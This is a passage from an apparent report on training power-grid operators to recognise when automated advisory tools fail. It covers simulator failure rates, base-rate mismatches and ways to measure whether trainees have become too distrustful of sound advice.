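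Control-room operators probably won't behave like Estonian pupils doing puzzles, but the pupils' figures illustrate how far the losses from rejecting advice can exceed the savings. If operators rejected 18 per cent more of the true warnings, they would ignore about 34 more and lose 3,400 units. Following 7 per cent fewer of the false warnings would save 70 units.

The training can be worthwhile if wrong advice is dangerous. With the same two changes in behaviour, its benefits would outweigh its harms once acting on a false warning did about five times as much harm as ignoring a true one. The crew of the Royal Majesty followed a navigation system onto a shoal, and following a wrong recommendation to open a switch can black out a district. For such tools, it may be sensible to accept that operators will reject some sound advice, particularly if they can do the job almost as well without the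 tool.

Practice with misses looks like a better choice for the overload tool than practice with false warnings. The tool misses ten overloads in seven months, and catching them all would be worth up to 1,000 units. Staged misses also give trainees no reason to ignore the warnings the tool does give. Watching more closely takes attention, though. The Berlin students who called up a third more information had only two simple side tasks, which were to record a reading every minute and to click on a symbol that appeared about as often. An operator in a storm would have to take the time from more important work.

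Practising with failures may also protect operators less than its supporters hope. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that training can't prevent automation bias in individuals or teams. That seems too strong if it means that training has no effect, since the staged failures above did reduce particular errors. But most of the students who had practised with misses still followed a false diagnosis an hour and a half later.

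### Students, short sessions and mild failures

None of these experiments used working grid operators. The Berlin students were mostly men in their twenties who had never seen the system before, and the AI lessons went to schoolchildren and online volunteers. Student samples may understate how readily operators would dismiss a sound warning, because experienced people may be quicker to reject advice. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), professional tutors and online crowd workers answered questions about tutoring, sometimes with an AI system's suggestions. The two groups did about equally well without suggestions. With three of the four kinds of suggestion, the tutors were wrong more often than the crowd workers when the system was right. The difference disappeared with the fourth kind, in which the system gave its reasons in writing and nothing else.

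Trainees also saw few failures. The aid in Berlin missed two faults in ten, and the students had seen it handle the other eight well. None of these experiments tested the course most likely to cause overshoot, in which trainees should reject the tool in scenario after scenario. The highest failure rate was in the hotel-review practice set, where the tool was wrong half the time, but that set had only eight cases.

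The process-control experiments lasted a few hours. Sauer and colleagues waited a week before testing people, and the French researchers waited two days. We don't know whether an hour of tool failures on the simulator still affects an operator six months later, or what effect repeating the training every year would have.

The most serious gap is that the process-control experiments measured only signs of too much trust. The researchers recorded how much students checked, how many faults they missed and how often they followed false diagnoses. The students could also check each diagnosis themselves, so any distrust might not have visibly hurt their performance. To detect excessive distrust, an experiment would have to give people correct advice with no time to check it and count how often they ignored it.

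## Why is it hard to match the failure rate in training to the rate on the job?

A training session contains too few advisories to show a rare failure at its true rate. It also contains so many emergencies that warnings come true far more often than they do at work. The utility may not know the tool's true failure rate in the first place. Experiments on visual search suggest that after practising with one rate, people keep acting as if it still applied, at least for a while, so these mismatches could affect how operators treat the real tool.

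### Too few advisories to show a rare failure

Suppose a diagnostic tool is right 99 times in 100. The chance that it gets all 20 advisories in a session right is 0.99 to the power of 20, or 82 per cent, so an instructor who leaves the tool alone will usually have no failure to show. If the instructor stages one failure, the rate in that session is 5 per cent, which is five times too high. A session of 20 advisories cannot show a lower rate except zero. If 100 trainees each saw 20 advisories from the unaltered tool, about 82 would see no failures, 16 would see one and two would see two.

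If one advisory in 100 fails on the job, training that matches that rate has to include 100 advisories for each failure. At one advisory every ten minutes, that takes nearly 17 hours. According to Bose and colleagues, each NERC certificate requires 30 hours of simulation training, and those hours also have to cover emergency drills and restoring the grid after a blackout.

A flawless session is also weak evidence. A tool with an error rate of 1 per cent would get 299 advisories in a row right almost 5 per cent of the time, so engineers need about 300 advisories without an error to be 95 per cent confident that the rate is under 1 per cent. If one error turns up, they need about 470. Twenty correct advisories in a row show only that the tool probably errs less than about 14 per cent of the time, which is far from enough for a trainee to conclude that it is nearly perfect.

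These calculations assume that errors occur independently, but an advisory tool's errors may come in clusters. If nobody has entered a line outage into the overload tool's model, the tool can repeat the same false warning all afternoon. Even 300 correct advisories from a quiet month are little evidence of how reliable the tool will be that afternoon.

About seven in 20 of the overload tool's warnings are false, so an instructor can show false warnings at their real rate. Misses are much rarer. In the seven months of the earlier example, the tool is silent for 9,712 half-hours and wrong in ten of them, or about one in 970. Bose and colleagues note that a simulator drill typically covers an eight-hour shift, or 16 half-hours. A single staged miss in such a drill makes the tool's silence seem wrong about 60 times as often as it is. Practising with misses may still be worthwhile, for the reasons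 given in the last section, but it can't also teach trainees how often misses happen.

### Too many emergencies to show a false warning

Staged failures make a tool look worse than it is, but a session with many real emergencies makes its warnings look more reliable than they are on the job. Suppose the instructor leaves the overload tool alone but arranges an overload in half of all half-hours, instead of one in 50. The hit rate is still 95 per cent and the false-alarm rate 1 per cent, but the predictive value is now 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.005), or 99 per cent, compared with 66 per cent on the job. A trainee who works through 20 of these half-hours will typically see nine or ten true warnings, and has a 90 per cent chance of seeing no false ones.

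Back at the console, three or four of the first ten warnings will probably be false. If 99 per cent of warnings were still true, three or more false ones in ten would turn up about once in 9,000 tries, so the operator has good reason to think that something has changed. The operator may suspect that the tool is broken, that an update has made it worse, or that the instructors oversold it. In fact, the tool is as good as it was in the simulator, but overloads are rarer on the job, so a larger share of its warnings are false. Training could therefore produce overshoot without any staged failures, particularly if people who expect the most from automation lose the most trust when it fails. This prediction comes from arithmetic and would need testing on operators.

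Crowded sessions also make the tool's silence less reliable. When half of all half-hours contain an overload, about 5 per cent of the half-hours without a warning contain one, compared with 0.1 per cent on the job. The same session can therefore teach trainees to trust the warnings too much and the silence too little.

An instructor might try to correct the first error by adding false warnings until only 66 per cent of warnings are true. That takes about five false warnings in every ten normal half-hours:

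| | On the job | Crowded session | Crowded session with added false warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-hours with an overload | 2% | 50% | 50% |
| Overloads that trigger a warning | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Normal half-hours that trigger a warning | 1% | 1% | 49% |
| Warnings that are true | 66% | 99% | 66% |
| Silent half-hours that hide an overload | 0.1% | 5% | 9% |

The added warnings restore the predictive value, which an operator needs when deciding whether to act. But they also make the tool seem to go off in half of all quiet half-hours, and they make the absence of a warning look even less safe. If the base rate is wrong, no adjustment can make all the other rows correct.

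The simulator can also remove errors that the tool would normally make. Bose and colleagues report that utilities usually buy the simulator from the company that supplied their control-room software, so both can use the same computer model of the grid. If the overload tool also predicts flows from that model, it should be nearly perfect in the simulator, because the simulated grid follows the same model. On the real grid, the model has mistakes and forecasts go wrong. Unless the instructor adds such mistakes to the simulation, trainees will see only failures that somebody invented.

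### Why the sessions are so crowded

Before simulators, new operators learned on the job from experienced ones. Bose and colleagues explain that emergencies are so rare that it could take an operator years to meet enough of them to become confident. Simulators exist largely to shorten that wait. If an instructor reproduced an ordinary eight-hour shift on the invented line, the trainee would have a 63 per cent chance of seeing no warning at all, and few utilities would take staff off the roster for that.

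Joint drills create pressure to simulate widespread disturbances. A hundred operators from different companies may take part, and all of them expect to face something unusual and learn from it, but a disturbance usually starts in one part of the grid and leaves much of it untouched. Bose and colleagues suggest building drills around events that affect a wide area, such as hurricanes, firestorms and extreme cold. For the hardest exercises, they describe programming a series of events that will become a cascading outage unless the operator stops it in 30 minutes or less.

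North American rules also call for training on emergencies. NERC's *Operations Personnel Training* standard, PER-005-2, requires utilities to list the real-time tasks on which reliability depends, train their system operators on them and verify that each operator can do their assigned tasks. It also requires emergency training on a simulator at organisations responsible for interconnection reliability operating limits, whose violation could cause instability or cascading outages over a wide area.

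The standard doesn't specify how many emergencies a session should contain. It requires the simulated grid to behave like the real one, but doesn't require events to occur as often as they really do, and it doesn't mention automated advisories. As evidence, it requires a training record showing that operators completed training that included simulation. One of its sample tasks begins with a violation of an operating limit, and the operator must bring the load on the line back within bounds. Every exercise built on that task contains a real violation, so the operator practises fixing violations but not judging whether a warning of one is true.

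An earlier version of the NERC standard required at least 32 hours of emergency training for each system operator every 12 months. PER-005-2 dropped the minimum on the grounds that each utility's own analysis should determine how many hours its staff need. A utility may therefore run as many quiet sessions as it likes, and the main obstacle is probably the cost of simulator time.

PER-005-2 still appears to be the current version. FERC, the US energy regulator, approved it with a two-year lead time in *North American Electric Reliability Corporation; Order Approving Reliability Standard* (2014). In Canada, the New Brunswick Energy and Utilities Board's *Reliability Standards* lists it beside standards that take effect in October 2026. Alberta is only now adopting it. *Operations Personnel Training*, from the province's grid operator, AESO, sets a date of July 2029 for a local edition.

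### What utilities know about their tools

To reproduce a tool's failure rate in a simulator, an instructor needs counts of its true warnings, false warnings and misses, broken down by grid conditions and software version. Published figures of this kind are hard to find. ERCOT lists ways grid operators can use machine learning in operations and planning. The US grid operator PJM (2024) describes five things an organisation needs to deploy and sustain AI, and four lessons from its own experiments. Accounts like these can help a utility decide what to try, but an instructor can't set a failure rate from them.

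A single accuracy figure can't replace those counts. The overload tool is right 98.9 per cent of the time if the half-hours when it gives no warning are included. An instructor who heard "99 per cent accurate" from the supplier might therefore make one in a hundred training warnings false, instead of the one in three that are false on the job.

Even a utility that logs every warning needs months to estimate their predictive value. After seven months and 288 warnings, its estimate would be 66 per cent, give or take about 5 points. That is precise enough for most purposes, but it is an average over days as different as a heatwave and a mild spring Sunday, so a training session that matched it would have the wrong failure rate for both.

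Splitting the record by conditions leaves fewer warnings in each part. If 27 of 30 warnings in a heatwave are true, the underlying rate of true warnings could be anywhere from about 74 to 97 per cent. Operators should follow warnings without checking when that rate is above 80 per cent, so 30 warnings are too few to settle what they should do in a heatwave. It is also difficult to establish which warnings were true when operators prevent the predicted overloads.

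An update can make a tool's record obsolete, because the new version may have fewer errors or different ones, and the count has to start again. A tool that gives one warning a month would take 25 years to give 300 warnings, and its supplier will surely change it before then. PER-005-2 requires utilities to verify operators' abilities within six months of adding or modifying a task. But an update can change how often a tool is wrong without changing the operator's task, so a utility could reasonably conclude that it has no new training to do.

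### Do people carry a practised rate with them?

The mismatch matters mainly if operators still expect the simulator's failure rate once they are on the job. The best evidence that they might comes from visual search, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. Researchers call the share of images that contain a target its prevalence, or base rate. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts that when Wolfe and colleagues cut the prevalence from 50 to 1 per cent in 2005, the share of targets that people missed rose from 7 to 30 per cent.

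*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence that this low-prevalence effect extends beyond students to trained radiologists and US airport screeners, and that drivers are less likely to notice road hazards when hazards become rare. One cause may be habit. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes how people who repeatedly answer "nothing there" can start to give that answer too quickly, before they have found a target that is present.

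Wolfe and colleagues later reduced the misses by inserting short blocks in which targets were common and people were told after each image whether they had been right. In the longer blocks in between, targets were rare and there was no feedback. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a review that pools many such experiments, reports that the short blocks made people readier to say that a target was present, and that this lasted when targets became rare again. It suggests that people used the blocks with feedback to estimate how common targets were overall. Schwark and colleagues got a similar result by falsely telling people that some of their "nothing there" answers had been misses. The people then found more of the rare targets.

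This carry-over is useful for a screener. But if trainees practise in a session where half the advisories are wrong, and they respond to wrong advisories as the searchers did to targets, they will return to work readier to judge any advisory wrong. They would catch more of the tool's errors but also reject more of its sound advice, because they would need less evidence to call an advisory wrong. The experiments involved people searching images without a tool's advice, so this is an analogy, though a fairly close one.

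How long the carry-over lasts probably depends on feedback. The searchers got none in the blocks with rare targets, so nothing corrected the impression they had formed. Operators who follow an overload warning get similarly little feedback, because the overload doesn't happen whether the warning was right or wrong. But the searchers went straight from one block to the next, whereas an operator may return to the console days after the course. In the experiment by Sauer and colleagues, differences in trust from training disappeared during a three-hour test, in which participants had plenty of new evidence.

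How quickly operators correct a low estimate from training depends on how many warnings they see at work. Suppose a course shows a trainee 20 warnings, of which only five are true, and the trainee gives every warning equal weight, whether it came in the simulator or at work. The trainee starts work believing that 25 per cent of warnings are true. If 66 per cent of warnings at work are true and the trainee sees ten a week, the estimate rises to 52 per cent after four weeks and 61 per cent after 14. With one warning a month, reaching 61 per cent would take nearly 12 years. Both calculations assume that the trainee finds out each time whether the warning was true.

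Godwin, Menneer and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding the contribution of target repetition and target expectation*, distinguish two ways in which frequent targets might change a search, through repeated exposure to the target and through the expectation of seeing it. If training does harm by creating a wrong expectation, an accurate briefing might undo it, but a briefing may not be enough if the harm comes from repetition.

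### Is the true rate even the right one to practise?

The low-prevalence effect is also an argument against matching the rate. If a tool fails once in 100 advisories and trainees practise at that rate, they may miss its failures the way searchers miss rare targets. The effect has proved hard to reduce. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that adding images with known targets to breast screening did not improve detection more than having two people read each image.

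Some of the effect is reasonable behaviour. If both kinds of error matter equally, the threshold formula given earlier implies that a searcher should demand 99 times stronger evidence for a target when targets appear in 1 per cent of images than when they appear in half. That searcher will miss more targets and still make fewer mistakes overall. But the errors seldom matter equally. If accepting a bad advisory does 99 times as much harm as rejecting a good one, the best threshold is the same as it was at 50 per cent.

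Staging more failures in training than the tool makes on the job may therefore make sense for tools whose mistakes are dangerous, but not for the overload tool's false warnings, because acting on a false warning does much less harm than ignoring a true one.

### Learning a rate by seeing it and by being told it

People can learn how often a tool fails from experience or from a description, and they may act differently depending on which. Psychologists study this with what *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* calls a computerised money machine. It has two buttons, and each click shows an amount drawn at random from a set of payoffs unknown to the person. In one version, people click as often as they like before making one choice that counts, while in another, every click counts. Researchers compare these choices with those of people who see the amounts and probabilities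 written down.

Hertwig and colleagues reported in 2004 that people who read about a rare event act as if it were more likely than it is, while those who learn from experience act as if it were less likely. *Aberrant decision-making as a risk factor for falls in aging* gives two explanations. People who learn from experience may never have encountered the rare event, or may have encountered it so long ago that more recent, ordinary outcomes influence them more. The first explanation fits the earlier example of 20 advisories, in which 82 trainees in 100 see no failures.

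*Probabilistic Representation Differences between Decisions from Description and Decisions from Experience* uses vaccination as an example. Parents who read about a rare side effect may overestimate its likelihood, while doctors who have given many vaccines without trouble may underestimate it. Similarly, an operator who has worked with the overload tool for a year without noticing a miss may be too relaxed when it gives no warning, while a new colleague who has only read the accident reports may be too nervous.

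Trainees experience a simulator failure directly, but it isn't rare, since it may occur once in 20 advisories or even more often. The usual tendency to underweight rare events therefore does little to stop trainees from giving the failure too much weight. If the instructor saves it for the last exercise of the day, its recency should give it extra weight.

The gap between experience and description also appears when outcomes are common. Ludvig and Spetch (2011), in *Of Black Swans and Tossed Coins*, tested gambles with two equally likely outcomes. People who read about such gambles tend to avoid risk with gains and accept it with losses, but those who learned the outcomes from experience took more risks with gains than with losses. So an operator who has seen that a third of the overload tool's warnings are false may act differently from one who has read it, even if both would give the same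 figure when asked.

Part of the gap may come from what people can remember. In *The role of information search and its influence on risk preferences*, Kopsacheilis (2017) compared people who read the odds with two groups who learned them by sampling, one of which could see a table of its earlier draws. The group with the table differed less from the people who read the odds than the other sampling group did. Participants also sensibly sampled more when a gamble contained rarer events. Operators can't do the same, because grid conditions determine when the next warning comes.

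All of this concerns gambles for money, in which people usually learn the outcome at once. Operators have colleagues, procedures and an engineering education, and they may know why a tool fails as well as how often. That knowledge could make them depend less on the failures they happen to have seen.

### Trainees know that something will happen

Even in a session with the right number of failures, trainees would expect trouble more than they do at work. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) tested how airline pilots respond to abnormal events in a simulator. Pilots handled the events well when they came as they usually did in training, but responded less appropriately and less consistently when the same events came unexpectedly. Predictable training had given them practice in carrying out a response, but perhaps too little in recognising when they needed one.

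Grid operators in an emergency drill are in a similar position. A trainee who expects an overload every other half-hour is right to believe nearly every warning, and will shift generation promptly. In a class on how the tool fails, the same trainee will sensibly doubt every warning. Expecting failures in class might protect operators from overshoot if they dismiss the staged failures as something that only happens there. It might also mean that they learn very little about the tool they will use on a quiet night shift, when they don't expect a warning.

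## How can a trainer tell that trainees have become too distrustful?

A trainer can give trainees a mixture of sound and wrong advisories and count how often they reject the sound ones. The trainer needs to count rejections of the wrong ones separately, because a trainee who rejects more advice after a course may be catching more mistakes, refusing more good advice, or both. Twenty or thirty advisories are enough to learn something about a class, but too few to judge one person.

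### Why a questionnaire or an agreement rate is not enough

Asking trainees how much they trust the tool is quick, and their answers are somewhat related to what they do. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between people's ratings of how far they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its recommendations, so the ratings accounted for only about 18 per cent of the variation in behaviour. People who made more use of the underlying evidence gave lower ratings, so a trainee's score might fall after a course because the trainee had learned to check. Ratings can also stay the same when behaviour changes, as they did when Peters and Scharlau told people to be sceptical.

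The agreement rate, which is the share of advisories that a trainee accepts, at least describes behaviour. But it doesn't separate good rejections from bad ones. Suppose two trainees, Ana and Ben, each see 20 sound advisories and 10 wrong ones:

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Sound advisories accepted (of 20) | 18 | 13 |
| Wrong advisories accepted (of 10) | 2 | 7 |
| All advisories accepted (of 30) | 20 (67%) | 20 (67%) |
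| Correct decisions (of 30) | 26 | 16 |

Ben's results are what we would expect if he had rejected a third of the advisories at random. Following every advisory would have given him 20 correct decisions, so his rejections made his results worse, whereas Ana's greatly improved hers. If both had accepted every advisory before the course, their agreement rates would have fallen by the same amount, and a trainer who saw only those rates could not tell them apart.

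Agreement rates hide similar differences among professionals. In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) analysed four medical studies with 330 clinicians and about 15,000 decisions. Clinicians and AI systems agreed in up to 81 per cent of cases, but the improvement in decisions from the advice varied widely. On MRI scans, clinicians tended strongly to keep their own first answer, which limited how much the AI system could help.

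A total score has a different weakness, because it depends on the mix of advisories in the test. A trainee who rejected everything would make 10 correct decisions out of 30 in Ana and Ben's test, but 20 out of 30 if the instructor had made 20 of the advisories wrong. A drill full of tool failures would therefore give high scores to trainees who are too distrustful. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* argues more broadly that researchers often conflate how people use advice with how good their decisions are.

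### Four things to measure

The most direct sign that a trainee has become too distrustful is the share of sound advisories they reject, which is 2 in 20 for Ana and 7 in 20 for Ben. The share of wrong advisories they accept, 2 in 10 for Ana and 7 in 10 for Ben, shows how well their distrust protects them from bad advice. A fall in this share is less encouraging if the trainee has also begun rejecting more sound advisories.

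Time to act is the time between when a sound advisory appears and when the operator first responds to it. It matters because a trainee may accept the advice too late to prevent an overload. But time to act is a poor sign of distrust by itself. In *AI Knows Best?*, professional tutors rejected more sound advice than lay participants did but took about as long over each task.

Checks per advisory is the number of independent sources the trainee consults before deciding. A rise in checking can be what the course intended, so the trainer should read it together with the rejections. A trainee who checks more and still accepts the sound advisories is being careful, though perhaps slow. The clearest pattern of excessive distrust is probably checking less and rejecting more, because the trainee is then dismissing warnings without looking into them. The test should also include some sound advisories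 that leave no time for a check, because checking can hide distrust.

All these counts weight every rejection equally, although some lead to far greater losses than others. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) argues that right-or-wrong scoring can't distinguish cases in which the person and the AI system were about equally likely to be right from cases in which their chances were very different. With the earlier values for the overload tool and no time to check, ignoring a warning loses 1 unit on average if the warning has a 10 per cent chance of being true, and 89 units if it has a 90 per cent chance. A trainer can allow for this by reporting rejections separately for conditions in which the tool is strong and conditions in which it is weak, or by adding up the average losses instead of the rejections.

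### Asking for the trainee's own answer first

A trainee who accepts a sound advisory may have trusted the tool, or may have reached the same conclusion alone. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore have people answer first, then see the advice, and then answer again. They discard the cases in which the first answer matched the advice and calculate two ratios from the rest:

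- relative AI reliance = wrong first answers changed to match sound advice / all wrong first answers that met sound advice
- relative self-reliance = right first answers kept despite wrong advice / all right first answers that met wrong advice

"Reliance" here means following advice or one's own judgement, not Meyer's trust in a tool's silence. Suppose Ana's first answers clashed with 8 of the 20 sound advisories, and she changed her answer in 6 of those cases. They also clashed with 9 of the 10 wrong advisories, and she kept her answer in 8. Her relative AI reliance is then 6/8, or 0.75, and her relative self-reliance is 8/9, or 0.89. A trainee who rejected everything would score 0 for AI reliance and 1 for self-reliance, and one who followed everything would score the reverse. Schemmer and colleagues keep the two ratios separate, and a trainer should too, since both of those trainees would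 average 0.5.

Relative AI reliance is the measure that falls when trainees become too distrustful, but it misses some of the most extreme distrust. A trainee might expect an overload, see the tool predict it too, and then change their mind because they think the tool is "always wrong". The measure doesn't count this case because the trainee's first answer matched the advice. It also excludes cases where the advice is wrong. Relative self-reliance covers only those cases, so a trainee who distrusts everything gets a perfect score on it. Neither measure accounts for how long trainees take, what they check or how much is at stake.

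Having trainees answer before they see the warning also changes the task, because an operator at work usually sees the warning before forming a view about the line. In the camouflaged-soldier experiments, the students who trusted their own judgment over a much better detector had given their answers before seeing its result. Trainees who answer first may defend their answers more stubbornly than they would at the console. A trainer could show the warning first in some exercises and after the trainees answer in others.

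*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people followed AI advice when they should. Thirteen reported how often people accepted wrong advice, but only eight reported how often they rejected sound advice. Ten used relative AI reliance, which measures how often people whose first answer was wrong switched to correct advice. Raees and Papangelis warn that questionnaires, agreement rates and counts of changed answers don't show whether people followed the right advice, and this applies to trainers as well as researchers.

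Even measures with the same name can use different denominators. The review's formula for "under-reliance" divides the number of sound advisories a person wrongly rejected by the number of cases in which the person first disagreed with the tool. *AI Knows Best?* divides it by the total number of sound advisories. Ana's two rejections are 12 per cent by the first method (2 of 17) and 10 per cent by the second (2 of 20), while one minus her relative AI reliance gives 25 per cent (2 of 8). A trainer who compares a class with a published figure needs to know which denominator the figure uses.

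### Reading the figures

The question-answering tournament in *AI, Take the Wheel* shows how much an average can hide. The quiz teams missed about 39 of 998 chances for help (3.9 per cent), and advice misled them in about 11 of 666 cases (1.7 per cent).

On 820 of the 998 occasions, however, the team had been unsure of its first answer, and then it missed the help only 1.1 per cent of the time. When the team had been confident, it missed the help 16.9 per cent of the time. The overall rate of 3.9 per cent is therefore low mainly because the team usually had no firm view to give up. Experienced operators will often have one, so a test made up only of unfamiliar problems could make their distrust look much smaller than it is.

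*AI Knows Best?* shows why a rejection rate needs a baseline. Its 47 professional tutors and 48 lay participants judged whether a tutor's praise of a student was effective, sometimes with an AI verdict that was right in 16 of every 20 cases. With only the verdict on the screen, tutors answered wrongly in 20.6 per cent of the cases that the AI had right, and lay participants in 13.4 per cent. The tutors therefore went against about one correct verdict in five, but they got even more of these cases wrong, 25.1 per cent, when they saw no verdict. Lay participants got 22.3 per cent wrong without one. The verdict removed about two fifths of the lay participants' errors and less than a fifth of the tutors'.

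The tutors' caution helped when the AI verdict was wrong, as they followed it 66 per cent of the time, against about 76 per cent for the lay participants. But their caution hurt them overall, because correct verdicts were four times as common as wrong ones. Following every verdict would have been more accurate than either group.

Trainees can also reject sound advice because they are overconfident in their own ability. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, note that people who overrate their own ability may underuse AI advice. Such a trainee might think the tool is good and still reject its advice, so showing them its record would not address the cause. Trainers can distinguish overconfidence from distrust by asking trainees to estimate how many of their own answers and how many of the tool's were right, then comparing both estimates with the actual scores.

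### How many advisories are enough?

Ana rejected 2 of 20 sound advisories. If we treat these as a random sample of her decisions, the 95 per cent interval for her true rejection rate runs from about 1 to 32 per cent. Ben rejected 7 of 20, which gives an overlapping interval of about 15 to 59 per cent. If the two had the same true rate, a gap at least as wide as the one between their results would still occur about one time in eight.

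A pass mark doesn't remove the problem. If a trainer sends back anyone who rejects four or more of the 20, a trainee whose true rejection rate is 10 per cent has a 13 per cent chance of being sent back, and one whose true rate is 30 per cent has an 11 per cent chance of passing. In a class of 30 satisfactory trainees, about four would be sent back. A poor result is a good reason to ask trainees about their thinking and set more exercises, but not to withhold a qualification.

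Collecting more advisories narrows the interval, but slowly. With 10 rejections in 100 advisories over five sessions, it still runs from 5 to 18 per cent. Estimates based on trainees' first answers are less precise because they use fewer cases. Ana's relative AI reliance rests on only eight, and its interval runs from 35 to 97 per cent. Published figures have the same weakness when researchers divide up their data. For example, quiz teams rejected 64.5 per cent of correct suggestions when one AI system shared their mistake, but that figure comes from 31 cases.

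Classes are easier to judge than individuals. Suppose 12 trainees each see 20 sound advisories before the course and 20 after it, and their rejections rise from 24 to 48 out of 240. If every decision were independent, chance would very rarely produce so large a rise. The decisions aren't quite independent, because one confusing advisory can confuse the whole class, so half the trainees should see the two sets in the opposite order. A second class that spends the same hours on other exercises would show whether the rise comes from the staged failures or from something like tiredness.

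The class average can still hide a trainee who has stopped using the tool. If ten trainees each see 20 sound advisories and reject 20 in total, each may have rejected two, which needs no attention, or one may have rejected all 20 and the others none. Twenty advisories are enough to show that this one trainee's rejection rate is high, since someone with a true rate below 83 per cent would hardly ever reject all 20.

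### What control-room logs can add

A classroom test can't show whether distrust lasts, or whether it appears only when operators are busy. Control-room software could record each advisory, the operator's response, the time it took and the displays the operator opened first. A utility could then compare the months before a course with the months after it, as long as the tool hadn't changed.

Someone still has to decide which logged advisories were sound. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have mostly developed their measures on tasks with a known right answer. At work, an operator who acts on a warning often removes the evidence of whether it was true. The quiz researchers had a small version of this problem when they studied teams that had silenced an AI teammate, because if an AI answered early and wrongly, nobody could know whether a human would have got the question right.

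For some overload warnings, engineers could estimate what would have happened if the operator had not acted. Suppose a line has a limit of 1,000 megawatts, and an operator answers a warning by moving 200 megawatts of generation to another power station, which cuts the line's flow by 60 megawatts. If the measured flow then peaks at 970, it would have reached about 1,030 without the change, so the warning was true. If it peaks at 900, the warning was false. If it peaks at 940, the estimate is about 1,000, which is too close to the limit to judge because the estimate is imprecise. Engineers should start from the measured flow rather than the tool's forecast, because using the forecast would tend to confirm the tool's warnings.

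Ignored warnings are easier to judge, since the overload either happened or didn't. Suppose operators ignored 40 of the overload tool's 288 warnings, and 15 of those 40 overloads occurred. If about 190 of the 288 warnings were true, operators ignored about 8 per cent of the true ones. The real figure could be higher, because a neighbouring control room may have prevented some of the other 25 overloads. The figure also covers the whole control room. With six crews sharing the work, each would have seen only about 32 true warnings in seven months, so an estimate for any one crew would be nearly as uncertain as one from the classroom.

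A log also doesn't show why an operator did nothing. Air traffic controllers left many alerts unanswered, apparently because they had already dealt with the conflict. Even switching a tool off can be sensible, and eight of the nine quiz teams gained points by silencing their AI teammates. A utility could ask operators to choose a reason when they reject an advisory, such as "checked, no overload expected", "already acting" or "no time". Busy operators will sometimes click whichever reason is nearest. Still, a rise in unchecked rejections on the kinds of days when the tool is normally dependable would give the trainer something specific to ask about.

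## How can training show failures without teaching distrust?

A trainer can tell operators how often a tool fails, explain its mistakes, teach them where it is weak, show them its successes, and have them practise checking it. Teaching them where it is weak has the strongest evidence. In two aviation experiments, people who learned this distinguished more clearly between conditions where the tool worked well and conditions where it worked badly, and were more willing to accept its advice in general. The other methods have weaker evidence, and some have side effects. Most of the tests measured trust ratings or overall scores rather than how often people rejected sound advice.

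### Stating the error rate

Operators who know that a third of the overload tool's warnings are false have no reason to trust it less when they see a false one. A training session has too few warnings for them to estimate the rate themselves, so the obvious remedy is to tell them the rate.

Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, tested this on 70 people at a Canadian university. The participants searched sonar images of the seabed for mines, and in some blocks an automated aid drew a box around anything it classified as a mine. Half the images contained a mine. The researchers kept the aid's accuracy at about 83 per cent but changed its mix of errors. In one block of 100 images it gave 6 false alarms and missed 11 mines, and in another it gave 12 false alarms and missed 5. Before each block, the researchers told one group whether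 the false-alarm rate was high or low and gave a figure.

The informed group trusted the aid more. Its members were about equally ready to report a mine in both blocks, whereas the other participants reported mines more readily in the block where the aid did, although mines were no more common there. But knowing the rate didn't help anyone find mines. After some practice, participants judged about 84 per cent of images correctly on their own and 81 or 82 per cent with the aid. Since the aid didn't improve accuracy, the experiment can't show whether informed people would make better use of a good one.

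The instructions also mistakenly overstated the false alarm rate, saying that false alarms would occur on 24 or 12 per cent of "the trials". Those figures applied only to the images without a mine, so the real share was half as large. The informed group therefore trusted the aid more even though the researchers had made it sound worse than it was. Perhaps people who are given no figure imagine a worse one, or perhaps they take openness as a sign of quality.

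A trainer could easily make a similar mistake. A trainee who hears that the overload tool has a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent will probably expect nearly every warning to be true. Telling the trainee that 190 of the last 288 warnings were true is harder to misread. Knocton and colleagues also suggest giving operators this proportion, the predictive value, but they leave it to future research.

Even a correct reliability figure can lead trainees to ignore true warnings. *Traffic Flow Management Tools* (Woroch, Zingale and Masalonis, 2017) cites a 2002 experiment by Wiegmann in which some people agreed with an automated aid about as often as it was supposed to be right. An operator who had no time to check the overload tool's warnings and followed a random 66 per cent of them would ignore about 65 true ones in seven months, at a cost of 6,500 units, and would save only 330 units by ignoring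 33 false ones. Trainees therefore need a rule for responding to warnings as well as the reliability figure.

### Explaining the mistake

A false warning may do less damage if people understand what caused it. In research on public hazard warnings, Dow and Cutter reported that false alarms did not make people less willing to act on later warnings, as long as they understood the event and the reason for the warning.

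Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, studied students doing the camouflaged-soldier task with an automated aid. The students at first considered the aid trustworthy. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids unless they had been told why the aid might err. This explanation increased their trust in the aid and their use of it, even when that trust was unwarranted.

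The explanation therefore preserved trust in both good and bad aids. The Estonian pupils had the opposite problem, since their lesson about ChatGPT's mistakes seems to have made them less willing to take any advice. An explanation can make an error feel resolved even though its cause remains and will produce the same error again.

A useful explanation of a mistake lets trainees predict the next one. If trainers explain that nobody had entered the outage on the northern line into the overload tool's model, trainees know to check for missing outages. "Forecasts are never perfect" applies to every warning the tool gives, so it can reassure trainees but can't help them judge a particular warning. Trainers can test an explanation by showing trainees some new warnings and asking which are most likely to be false. They should also say whether engineers have since fixed the cause, because a fault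 that no longer exists is no reason to doubt the current version.

### Teaching where the tool is weak

Cohen, Parasuraman and Freeman argued in 1998 that training should help people recognise when a decision aid deserves trust. A general caution can only raise or lower trust in all situations at once.

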